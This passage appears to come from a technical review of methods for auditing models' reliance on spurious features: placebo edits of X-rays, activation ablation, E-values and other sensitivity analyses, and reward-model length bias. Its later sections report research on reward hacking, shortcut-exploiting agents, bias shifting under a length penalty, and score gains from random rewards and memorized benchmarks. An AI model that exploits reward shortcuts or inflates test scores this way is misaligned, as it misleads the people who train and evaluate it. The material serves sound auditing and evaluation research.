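Measured placebo effects vary. *PRISM* (2025), which introduces an X-ray editor, found that reconstructing images without editing them changed a classifier's outputs by close to zero. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) found a larger effect on Qwen3.5-9B, a model that answers questions about pictures. For 500 examples, the researchers asked an image editor either to remove an object or, as a placebo, to preserve everything. They measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved, on a scale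 from 0 to 1. When the model reasoned step by step, the placebo moved them by 0.079, and removing the object moved them by 0.060 more. Removing the object clearly mattered, but the placebo alone produced a shift more than half as large as removal did.

Xing and colleagues used a different control, in which they flipped the original images, shifted them slightly or changed their colours. The classifiers' reactions to these changes stayed flat as the planted bias increased, which is evidence against a general sensitivity to altered images. These images never passed through the generator, so the control can't measure the generator's artefacts.

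*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions for a sound editor. Here, edit(x, a, b) means image x with the feature changed from a to b.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Composition | edit(x, a, a) = x: changing nothing returns the same image |
| Reversibility | edit(edit(x, a, b), b, a) = x: changing the feature and changing it back returns the same image |
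| Effectiveness | The feature in edit(x, a, b) has the value b |

Reversibility applies only if the original image can in principle be recovered from the edited one. Checking effectiveness usually requires another classifier, and Monteiro and colleagues warn that this classifier may also use shortcuts. The measured success rate also depends on which classifier is used. When Xing and colleagues had six classifiers judge the same edits for fluid around the lungs, the rate ranged from 32% to 47%.

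A placebo that leaves the feature at its existing value can be too easy to pass. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) presents an editing method that provably returns the original when asked for the existing value. This property is useful, but an editor that has it will always pass the placebo, even if its real edits leave artefacts. For such an editor, the auditor should use a placebo that makes a real but irrelevant change of similar size, such as replacing one portable scanner's text with that of an identical machine. The random patches in the COVID-19 audit served this purpose.

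This kind of placebo can't show whether adding the portable signature also makes the lungs look worse, because the placebo never adds that signature. One way to check is to test the edit on a model trained on balanced data, where the scanner was unrelated to pneumonia. Using the scanner would not have helped that model predict pneumonia during training, so a large change in its output suggests that the edit changed something else. Radiologists could also compare the lungs in the two versions without knowing which is which.

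The auditor also needs the opposite check, on a model with a planted shortcut. Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into 99% of their bathroom pictures and 1% of their shower pictures. They could add or remove the object exactly, so they knew its true effect on the classifier was 0.694. The estimate from their generator was 0.651 when it produced both images in each pair, but only 0.345, about half the true effect, when they compared a real image with a generated one.

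Goyal and colleagues also ran two quick checks on pictures of coloured digits. Changing the digit itself had an effect of 0.152, close to the maximum of 0.2, and changing a dummy feature unrelated to the digit had an effect of 0.003. Passing both checks does not prove other estimates are right, as they note, but failing either suggests that those estimates are badly wrong.

### Changing activations instead of images

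An auditor with access to a network's internals can change its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. One method finds a direction d in these numbers that separates portable from fixed images and removes it. If v is the list of activations for an image and d has length 1, the new list is

v′ = v − (v · d) d

The rest of the network then runs on v′. If the output changes, the network was using information along that direction. Training a classifier to recover the scanner from v cannot show this. *CausaLM* (2020) applied a related idea to text, estimating a concept's effect by comparing a model's ordinary internal representation with one trained to leave the concept out.

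The same problems arise when the auditor edits activations inside the network. The direction for the scanner may also encode severity, other directions may still encode the scanner, and v′ may be unlike any activation a real image produces. As a placebo, the auditor can remove a random direction, scaled so that the activations change by the same amount, or swap in activations from a similar patient on the same scanner. If removing random directions changes the flags as much as removing the scanner direction does, the result gives no evidence about whether the network relies on the scanner. Testing the method on a network with a planted shortcut shows whether it can detect reliance at all.

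## Sensitivity analysis for what was not measured

An auditor who has only a model's logs, or who can't edit the suspected feature cleanly, has to rely on the records. In the invented hospital, the model's flag rate is 2.23 times as high on the portable scanner after adjustment for diagnosis, but nobody recorded severity. Gaps like this are common. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* notes that many medical imaging datasets lack even basic social and demographic information.

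Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong the missing variable would have to be to change the conclusion, though it can't recover the variable itself. Someone who knows the hospital then judges whether the variable could be that strong.

Here the scanner is the exposure, the model's flag is the outcome and severity is the unmeasured confounder. The calculation tests the claim that the model uses the scanner, and does not search for unknown features. Even if a hidden variable could explain the whole association between scanner and flag, the model might still have a shortcut. Suppose each ward puts its own text on its images and decides which scanner to use. The ward would then confound this comparison, and a model that read the text would be using a shortcut even if it ignored the scanner.

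### From smoking to the E-value

In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer. In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* that the excess risk among smokers was too large for a hidden factor like this to explain. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) summarizes the argument. If smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers and smoking itself does nothing, the hidden factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a factor.

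The algebra is short. Suppose the exposure has no effect, and a hidden factor multiplies the risk by g. A share p₁ of exposed people have the factor, and a share p₀ of unexposed people. The observed risk ratio is then

(1 + (g − 1)p₁) / (1 + (g − 1)p₀)

The ratio that the factor can produce on its own can't exceed p₁/p₀, however large g is. This is Cornfield's inequality. The ratio can't exceed g either, so if the factor alone explains the observed ratio, both p₁/p₀ and g must be at least that large.

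Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, found a stricter condition. If p₁/p₀ is at most R, the expression above is largest when every exposed person has the factor and 1/R of the unexposed do. Substituting those values gives the *bounding factor*:

B = (R × g) / (R + g − 1)

The true risk ratio is at least the observed one divided by B. Ding and VanderWeele proved this for any number of hidden confounders with any number of levels. In the general version, each level of the hidden variable has a ratio, its prevalence among exposed people divided by its prevalence among unexposed people, and R is the largest of these. The ratio g is the highest outcome risk at any level divided by the lowest, in whichever exposure group gives the larger ratio.

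A historical study of smoking and lung cancer found a risk ratio of 10.73. A gene that just met Cornfield's condition, with both ratios equal to 10.73, would have a bounding factor of 5.63, so smoking would still multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least 1.91.

The *E-value* is the value that both ratios must reach, if they are equal, to explain an association away completely. Setting R = g = E and B = RR gives

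E² / (2E − 1) = RR, so E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value for smoking is 20.95. If one of the confounder's ratios is below the E-value, the other must be above it to explain away the association, and only the bounding factor shows whether a particular pair is large enough. For example, a confounder with ratios of 5.5 and 3.1 can't explain away an observed ratio of 3, even though both exceed 3, because their bounding factor is 2.24.

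### The pneumonia model

The adjusted ratio of 2.23 has an E-value of about 3.9. A severity variable with both ratios equal to 3 has a bounding factor of 9/5 = 1.8 and could lower the adjusted ratio to about 1.24, close to the 1.27 found by editing the images.

This is a worst case, in which all the patients on the portable scanner and a third of the others are severely ill. If the shares were 60% and 20%, severe illness would still be three times as common among patients on the portable scanner, but the ratio would fall only to 1.42.

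Ding and VanderWeele's guarantee applies within groups of patients who are alike on the measured variables, so the auditor should repeat the calculation separately for each diagnosis. The last two columns show how much of the ratio remains if both of severity's ratios are 3, and the result of the editing experiment.

| Patients | Observed ratio | Lower 95% limit | E-value | E-value for the limit | Left after severity | Found by editing |
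|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both diagnoses, equal weight | 2.23 | 1.98 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Pneumonia | 1.58 | 1.41 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.88 | 1.15 |
| No pneumonia | 10 | 7.2 | 19.5 | 13.8 | 5.6 | 2.03 |

A confounding effect of severity this strong could explain the entire association among patients with pneumonia, but far from all of it among patients without pneumonia. The false alarms, which occur only in patients without pneumonia, are therefore much better evidence that the model uses the scanner.

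The table also shows that the agreement between 1.24 and 1.27 is mostly luck. Among patients without pneumonia, editing gave a ratio of 2.03, so something other than the edited signature must account for a factor of 4.9. A confounder with two equal ratios would need each to be about 9.3 to do that. Either severity has a very large effect for these patients, or the edit left signs of the scanner in the images.

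The choice of outcome also changes the E-value. Among pneumonia patients, the model misses 40% on the fixed scanner and 5% on the portable one, a ratio of 8, which gives an E-value of about 15. Using flags as the outcome for the same patients gives an E-value of 2.5. Both figures are correct, but they refer to severity's effects on different outcomes, misses and flags, so an auditor should report both.

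Odds ratios cause a similar problem. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of an odds ratio before calculating the E-value if at least 15% of people have the outcome. The pneumonia model flags 51% of images, and the odds ratio for the scanner, combined across diagnoses, is about 16. Treating that as a risk ratio gives an E-value of 31, and taking the square root first gives 7.3. Neither is close to 3.9, so anyone who has the flag rates should use them directly.

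### Could severity be that strong?

An E-value of 20 was very convincing for smoking because a gene with such large effects was implausible. The same value is less convincing for a model, since a good model's output *should* depend very strongly on the patient's condition.

In the earlier example, the model is perfect and the laboratory test is wrong for 10% of patients. Among patients with a negative test, the model would flag 31% of those on the portable scanner and 2.7% of those on the fixed one. The ratio is 11.4 and the E-value is 22, even though the model ignores the scanner. The hidden confounder is the patient's true diagnosis, which determines every flag. Its outcome ratio is therefore infinite, which exceeds any E-value. Auditors need to consider label errors as a possible confounder before they treat a large E-value as evidence against confounding.

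The link between severity and the scanner may be very strong too, because staff choose the scanner based on how ill the patient is. As R grows, the bounding factor approaches g. If nearly everyone on the portable scanner were severely ill and almost nobody on the fixed one were, severity would only have to raise the flag rate by a factor of 2.23 to explain the pooled result. The figure of 3.9 assumes the two ratios are equal, and there is no reason to expect that at this hospital.

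*Rosenbaum's bounds* (1987) limit only how strongly the hidden variable is linked to the exposure, and let it predict the outcome perfectly. Suppose the auditor forms 400 pairs of patients, 200 for each diagnosis, with one patient from each scanner in every pair. At the hospital's flag rates, about 182 pairs would contain exactly one patient flagged by the model, and in 171 of those the flagged patient would be the one on the portable scanner. If the scanner had no effect and nothing was hidden, the expected number of such pairs would be 91 instead of 171.

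The next step is to suppose that a hidden variable could give one member of a pair up to Γ times the other's odds of getting the portable scanner. The flagged patient could then be the one on the portable scanner in up to Γ/(1 + Γ) of the pairs, even if the scanner had no effect. A count of 171 out of 182 remains statistically significant, at the one-sided 5% level, until Γ reaches about 9. A very ill patient could easily have more than nine times the odds of a mildly ill one, so hidden differences in severity could still explain the count.

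Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, describe a common criticism of Rosenbaum's model and the closely related marginal sensitivity model. Γ has to cover the worst case, so a small group of patients with extreme confounding can determine the value used for all patients. They propose limiting the average strength of confounding instead, which gave a lower bound much closer to the truth in their simulated example.

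### The robustness value and benchmarks

Without a comparison, an auditor will struggle to judge whether a risk ratio of 3.9 is plausible. Cinelli and Hazlett's *robustness value* (2020) expresses a confounder's strength as the share of variation it explains, so the auditor can compare it with variables the hospital recorded.

The method uses linear regression. If the auditor predicts the flag (1 or 0) from the scanner and the diagnosis, the coefficient for the scanner is 0.40, the same as the adjusted gap of 40 points. Three quantities determine how much of this a hidden variable could explain:

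- a, the share of the variation in flags that the hidden variable explains, out of what the scanner and diagnosis leave unexplained
- b, the share of the variation in scanner choice that it explains, out of what the diagnosis leaves unexplained
- P, the share of the variation in flags that the scanner explains, out of what the diagnosis leaves unexplained

With f² = P / (1 − P), the largest possible bias, as a fraction of the estimate, is

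√(a × b / (1 − b)) / f

The robustness value is the share r at which a = b = r is just enough to reduce the estimate to zero. Setting the fraction to 1 gives r² / (1 − r) = f², so

r = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

In the hospital's data, P is 0.227 and f² is 0.293, which gives a robustness value of 41%. Severity would have to explain 41% of the remaining variation in both scanner choice and flags to remove the gap.

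The diagnosis, the obvious benchmark, explains 36% of the variation in scanner choice and 31% of the variation in flags that remains after accounting for the scanner. Both figures are below 41%, so it seems severity would have to be stronger than the diagnosis.

But that comparison should use only the variation that the diagnosis leaves unexplained, which is 64% for scanner choice. If severity explained another 36 points, it would explain 36/64, or 56%, of that remainder. The same correction for the flags gives 46%. A severity variable that added as much as the diagnosis could therefore remove the whole gap, and one that added half as much could reduce it from 40 points to about 18. Cinelli and Hazlett's benchmarks include a correction of this kind.

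Linear regression is a crude description of yes-or-no flags. Veitch and Zaveri (2020), in *Sense and Sensitivity Analysis*, developed a similar method that works with any model of the recorded data, including neural networks. An *Austen plot* shows a curve through all the combinations of strength at which a hidden confounder would produce a chosen amount of bias, and marks where each recorded variable falls. In a study of blood-pressure drugs, they chose a bias equal to the whole estimated effect. A hidden confounder as influential as age could have produced about that much bias, but no other recorded variable or group of variables was as influential.

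They recommend grouping related variables before making the comparison. If a hospital recorded oxygen level, breathing rate and temperature, each might seem unimportant because the other two carry much of the same information. Together, the three could be a strong benchmark for severity.

An auditor with access to the patients' charts can do better than any benchmark by asking a doctor to grade severity for a random sample of a few hundred patients. The sample would give rough values for the confounder's two ratios, which the auditor could use in the bounding factor instead of guesses.

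### The dispute over E-values

E-values spread quickly. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that together reported 516 E-values by the end of 2018. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings.

Critics object that an E-value contains no information about confounders. Sjölander and Greenland (2022) call it "merely a transform of the observed risk ratio" in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* Xiang and colleagues inadvertently illustrate this. They gave four chatbots the results of four published studies without the E-value formula, and three reproduced all 11 E-values exactly. But when asked what an E-value of 1.32 meant for one study, Claude said it was "highly likely" that confounding could explain the result, while the other three answered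 "possibly".

Critics disagree about whether E-values make results look too secure or too fragile. Ioannidis and colleagues warn that dozens of weak confounders could together exceed a high E-value. Greenland argues that a low E-value can cause needless alarm, because adjusting for recorded variables such as age also removes part of the confounding from unrecorded ones. MacLehose and colleagues call it "unwarranted paranoia" to calculate E-values for confounders that nobody suspects.

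Sjölander and Greenland showed by simulation that both warnings can be right. They used Swedish records of 288,253 cancer patients to study whether a group of common painkillers was associated with later psychiatric diagnoses. For the simulation, they assumed that the 14 recorded background variables were the only confounders, so they could leave some out of the adjustment and compare the result with the known answer.

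With all 14 confounders left out, the observed risk ratio was 1.24 and the true one was 1.15, a bias of 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. But the confounders' actual risk ratios were 9.93 with the exposure and 261 with the outcome. These are maximums over every combination of the 14 variables, so they compare extremely unusual patients with each other. The bounding factor calculated from them implies only that the true risk ratio is at least 0.13, which is useless. Adjusting for more variables removed the bias but lowered the E-value only to 1.57.

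A confounder's true ratios can be far above the E-value even when there is hardly any bias. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads an E-value as a measure of trustworthiness, but the bound is still correct, since a confounder whose ratios are too weak can't explain the association.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people misuse E-values. They have never offered cut-offs for a large or small E-value, because the cut-offs would depend on the exposure, the outcome and the variables already adjusted for. They think the method is most useful when researchers know of one unmeasured confounder, or have measured all the known ones. If three or four important confounders are unmeasured, even a large E-value provides little evidence, and the data are probably unsuitable for the question.

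They recommend that researchers calculate E-values for both the estimate and its confidence limit, name the likely confounders, and compare the E-values with the associations of measured variables. But of the 87 papers in the review, 33 gave an E-value only for the estimate, and just 34 named specific unmeasured confounders. Papers without E-values were no better, as 52 of the 69 in a comparison group apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

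VanderWeele and Mathur also suspect that researchers report E-values mostly when the values are large, and they want journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis in every observational study.

The pneumonia audit seems to fit the defenders' best case, with severity as the one known unmeasured confounder, if severity is defined simply. "Severity" could mean anything from a three-level grade to a dozen measurements, and with a dozen the maximum ratios could become as extreme as those in the Swedish data. The auditor should therefore define severity as a simple grade before asking doctors how strong its effects might be, though the calculation will then cover only that grade.

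### Uses on learned models

The closest applications to machine learning concern fairness and privacy. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) studies models that are meant to give a person the same prediction they would have received as a member of another group. Building such a model requires a causal graph, and hidden confounding can make the graph wrong.

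One example is predicting law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores, both of which race may influence. The method tests a fair predictor that uses only the parts of those grades and scores that the assumed causal model does not attribute to race or, for the test scores, to earlier grades.

1. Fit the causal model on the assumption that these leftover parts are independent of each other, and train the predictor on them.
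2. Fit a second causal model in which a hidden cause makes the leftover parts correlated, with a correlation of p.
3. Use the second model to work out what each student's grades and scores would have been in another racial group, and measure how much the prediction changes.
4. Find the largest change for any p up to a chosen limit.

An auditor can also work backwards by choosing an unacceptable level of unfairness, finding the smallest limit on p that allows it, and asking experts whether a correlation that strong is plausible. Kilbertus and colleagues report that, even with strong confounding, fairness deteriorated less for these predictors than for standard ones. In principle, the same analysis could be done with the scanner in place of race. But the method needs an equation for every variable, which is practical for grades and test scores and much harder for the pixels of an X-ray.

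Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, face almost the same situation as an auditor with only logs. A privacy audit checks whether a model reveals which examples were in its training data. The standard method randomly includes or excludes examples before training the model, which outsiders can't do. Cebere and colleagues instead compare examples known to be in the training data with examples known not to be.

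The two sets may differ for other reasons. If the first contains books from before 2020 and the second contains books from after 2023, vocabulary alone can separate them, even if the model's output never changes. The researchers therefore estimate each example's *propensity score* (the probability that it belongs to the training set given its content) and correct the audit for what the content alone could reveal. In tests that included an image classifier and the small language model GPT-2, ignoring these differences could make the audit invalid. The corrected audits remained valid and could still detect leakage when the two sets overlapped enough.

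This adjusts for observed differences, like comparing patients with the same diagnosis. The method allows for uncertainty in the estimated scores, but its corrections have no equivalent of R or g to account for a difference that the propensity model misses.

Karlsson and Krijthe instead test for hidden confounding with data from several environments, such as hospitals. Suppose hospitals differ in how they assign scanners and, independently, in how often the model flags similar patients on a given scanner. Without hidden confounding, the first difference should not help predict the second. If severity varies between hospitals and affects both, the two will tend to vary together. The test needs data from many hospitals and assumes that their practices vary independently. A hospital group that buys the same machines and writes the same admission rules for all its sites would break that assumption.

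None of these three methods calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain a model's apparent use of a named spurious feature. The calculations for the pneumonia model use the formulas from epidemiology, and an auditor could test how well those formulas apply to trained models by copying the Swedish simulation. The auditor would add a scanner mark with a known effect to a set of X-rays, hide a recorded confounder such as age, and check whether the values of R and g that doctors suggest as plausible give a bound that is correct and narrow enough to be useful.

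## Language models and reward models

A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's answers. To train one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and adjust the network until preferred answers tend to score higher. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

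Developers then use the scores for reinforcement learning, where the language model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple check of the answer can often replace the reward model.

An auditor can treat a reward model much like the pneumonia classifier, with a prompt and an answer as the input and a score as the output. Unlike the classifier, a reward model affects its own later inputs, because training a language model on the scores changes the answers it produces. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, this training will produce more answers that exploit it.

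### When is length legitimate?

The best-known suspected spurious feature is the length of the answer. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 700,000 comparisons, and in about 60% of them the preferred answer was longer than the rejected one. Always picking the longer answer would therefore be right about 60% of the time.

| Arrow | Reason |
|---|---|
| Prompt → content and length | Some questions need more explanation than others |
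| Content → length | More information usually takes more words |
| Content → rater's choice | Raters want correct and useful information |
| Length → rater's choice | A long answer can look thorough, or be tiresome to read |

Content affects both length and the rater's choice, so it is a confounder, like severity in the hospital example. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers therefore mixes the effect of length with the effect of content. Length also mediates between content and choice, so it is hard to classify as simply legitimate or spurious.

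Length is a spurious feature when padding alone raises the score. It can also be part of the task, as when a user asks for a one-sentence summary, and a longer answer may deserve a higher score because it includes a necessary warning. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore allows a reward model to respond to length in general, but not when correctness is held fixed. The paper tests this on school mathematics, where a solution can be expanded or compressed and remain correct. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, gave higher scores to the longer solutions, while some of the newest reward models overcorrected and gave them lower scores.

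Most answers are harder to edit than a sum because the words that make an answer longer also carry its meaning and style. An auditor can replace the text in the corner of an X-ray without changing the lungs, but lengthening an answer means adding something, such as facts, examples, caveats or repetition, and each may affect the score differently. "The effect of length" therefore has no definite meaning until the auditor specifies what to add. Even a careful placebo can't match everything. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) gave code-writing models placebo feedback with the same template and number of bullet points as the real feedback, but the two could still differ in length and wording.

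### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) ask a language model to make an answer longer or shorter without changing anything else. They compare three ways of estimating the effect of length on a reward model's score.

- **Naive:** subtract the average score of short answers from that of long ones. Differences in content distort the result.
- **Single rewrite:** compare each answer with a rewritten version of the opposite length. This keeps the topic the same, but the rewriter may also correct typos and tidy the formatting.
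- **RATE:** rewrite the answer again to reverse the change in length, and compare the two rewritten versions with each other.

If R is the score for a given prompt and y is the original answer, RATE calculates

effect for a long answer = R(lengthen(shorten(y))) − R(shorten(y))

effect for a short answer = R(lengthen(y)) − R(shorten(lengthen(y)))

and averages these over all the answers. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so its usual corrections affect both scores and tend to cancel out, as with a placebo edit. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two main assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of length.

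The researchers tested RATE on a case with a known answer by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the score. One misspelled review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after the rewriter made it begin with a consonant, and −5.6 again after a second rewrite restored the vowel. By the single-rewrite method, starting with a vowel would appear to lower the score by 2 points, while RATE correctly gives an effect of 0. As the researchers added more typos, the other two estimates moved further below zero and RATE's stayed close to it.

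For leading reward models, the naive method estimated much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, but smaller effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the length bias reported for reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive comparison. RATE also showed less improvement than the naive method did in one reward model designed partly to reduce length bias.

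RATE may underestimate the effect of length on reward scores. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers with their scores before and after rewriting. Across these eight, the average effect of length is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with RATE, which compares the first rewrite with a second one that tries to reverse the change. In one example, a list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, the longer version 0.174, and the version shortened again 0.163. The shortened version still explains a point that the original only listed. If the second rewrite keeps some of the added detail, RATE compares two fairly detailed answers and may miss part of the effect of lengthening the original. Eight examples are too few to confirm this, but an auditor should report the length of every version next to the estimate.

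### Answers to the wrong question

Liu and colleagues start from a causal graph in which the rater's choice depends on how well each answer suits the prompt and on *artifacts*, such as length or bold type, that don't depend on the prompt. This suggests a negative control in which the auditor shows the reward model two answers with an unrelated prompt. Since neither answer addresses that prompt, a strong preference for one must come from something other than relevance. The control isn't perfect, because the preference could reflect a real difference in quality, such as clearer writing, rather than an artifact.

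Liu and colleagues trained on such pairs, labelled as ties, and added pairs in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one. As a positive control, they put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the preferred answers in the training data, then trained one reward model in the ordinary way and one with the extra pairs. Each model then chose the best of 8 or 64 candidate answers, some of which had the phrase. The phrase influenced the ordinary model's choices more.

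Without the planted phrase, the answers chosen from 8 candidates averaged 3,072 characters with the ordinary reward model and 1,770 with the model given extra training. This suggests that the ordinary model had learned to favour length, although the extra training could also have changed the other model's preferences in other ways. Leaving out the ties made little difference to language models trained on the scores, so most of the improvement came from the on-topic and off-topic pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes another method, Crome, which instead alters the legitimate features to create training examples that strengthen their influence.

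### Training finds the missing cases

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies reward models trained on a fixed set of recorded behaviour. *Reward confusion* occurs when the true reward depends on one feature but the reward model learns to use another that is highly correlated with it in the recordings.

In several of the tasks, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when it stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success. A reward model that rewards calm water would do well on more recordings of the same kind. But an agent trained on its scores can earn the reward by stopping anywhere, which produces calm water away from the goal, a combination missing from the data. Other tasks use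 the colour or position of an object as the spurious feature.

Chen and colleagues ran each method five times per task. On a task where the agent also had to avoid lava, standard training had an average return of 8.70 with a spread of 12.83, because the result depended heavily on whether a run had learned the spurious goal. Their method, which asks for the most informative comparisons and builds a full ranking from them, averaged 17.65 with a spread of 1.97. Five runs are few, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Still, with a spread as large as that of standard training, an auditor who examined only one run could easily miss the problem.

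Removing a known shortcut can lead a model to exploit another during training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on a reward model's scores, with and without a length penalty, using four runs for each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens (pieces of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
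| AUC of stated confidence for separating right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so an audit that used only that test would have missed both problems.

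They also re-examined a published method for removing length bias. Across five reward models, the method reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all the prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this correlation was larger in magnitude than the original one. The prompt affects both length and score, so it confounds the pooled comparison. An audit should compare answers to the same prompt, as reinforcement learning does.

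Lamparth and colleagues proved more generally that no benchmark score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved to another feature, even if the true quality of each answer is known. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to tell the two apart. They recommend using both the original and the corrected reward model to train a language model, or to pick the best of many answers, and measuring how the length, confidence and flattery of the resulting answers change. This can detect a shift only if someone has chosen to measure the feature the bias moved to.

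### Random rewards as a negative control

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that gets better at mathematics after training that rewards correct answers learned the skill from the reward. They repeated the training with rewards that contained little or no information about correctness. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

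| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin toss acts like a placebo because the training is otherwise the same. Correct rewards appear to add 29.1 points when the trained model is compared with the untrained one, but only 7.7 when it is compared with the one trained on coin tosses. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Spurious rewards also did little for most other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, and sometimes made them worse.

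Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to Qwen's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65% of answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were more often correct. Training with random rewards raised the share above 90%. Without training, making the model start its answer with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%.

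A random reward can strengthen a habit because the training algorithm *clips* large changes, for example by ignoring any change that would take a token's probability outside 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. Without clipping, random rewards should cancel out, because the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers. But a token with a probability of 90% can reach the lower limit, 72%, and can't reach the upper one, 108%, so clipping restrains decreases in likely tokens more than increases. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the gains depended on chance. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

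In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation, that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, a form of stripped input. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

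Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and reversed rewards made the model worse. This supports the memorization explanation, but long sums are also a different kind of problem from competition problems, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Part of the original gain also came from the prompt format. Qwen did much worse when its prompts used the official chat format, and training mainly brought it back to the level it could already reach without that format.

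Later results show that memorization is an incomplete explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two tasks, and the model almost never wrote code on either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens, so any gains could not have come from those questions. Random rewards still greatly improved an OLMo model when the tokens appeared inside a template for a mathematics problem, but barely improved it when they appeared alone.

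The role of clipping is also disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Whichever explanation is right, a higher score after training is weak evidence about what the model learned from the reward unless the study also tested a placebo reward.

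### An audit with a negative-control threshold

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model trained with spurious rewards retrieved memorized answers mainly in layers 18 to 20. Restoring the original weights in part of those layers lowered accuracy from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 questions whose answers the model was suspected of having memorized. Accuracy on a selection of questions from the newer LiveMathBench stayed at 70%.

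They turned this into an audit of individual answers:

1. Train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognize questions the model has probably memorized.
2. Run the probe on negative-control prompts, where a high score would be a false alarm, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores.
3. For any question above the threshold, halve the activity of 50 selected neurons in layer 19.
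4. Check whether the model still gets the answer right.

| Questions | Above the threshold | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, wrong before training and right after | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

Of the 330 questions in the four comparison sets, 3 exceeded the threshold, close to the expected 1%. Choosing the threshold from negative controls prevents an auditor from adjusting it to make the suspicious questions stand out.

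The result for MATH-500 is harder to interpret. The model lost 19 of the 79 flagged correct answers. Its memory of the other 60 may be spread over other layers, or it may not have needed memory to get them right. Yan and colleagues had selected only questions the model got right, so accuracy started at 100% and any disturbance could only lower it. Halving 50 random neurons on the same questions would show how much of the drop comes from disturbance alone.

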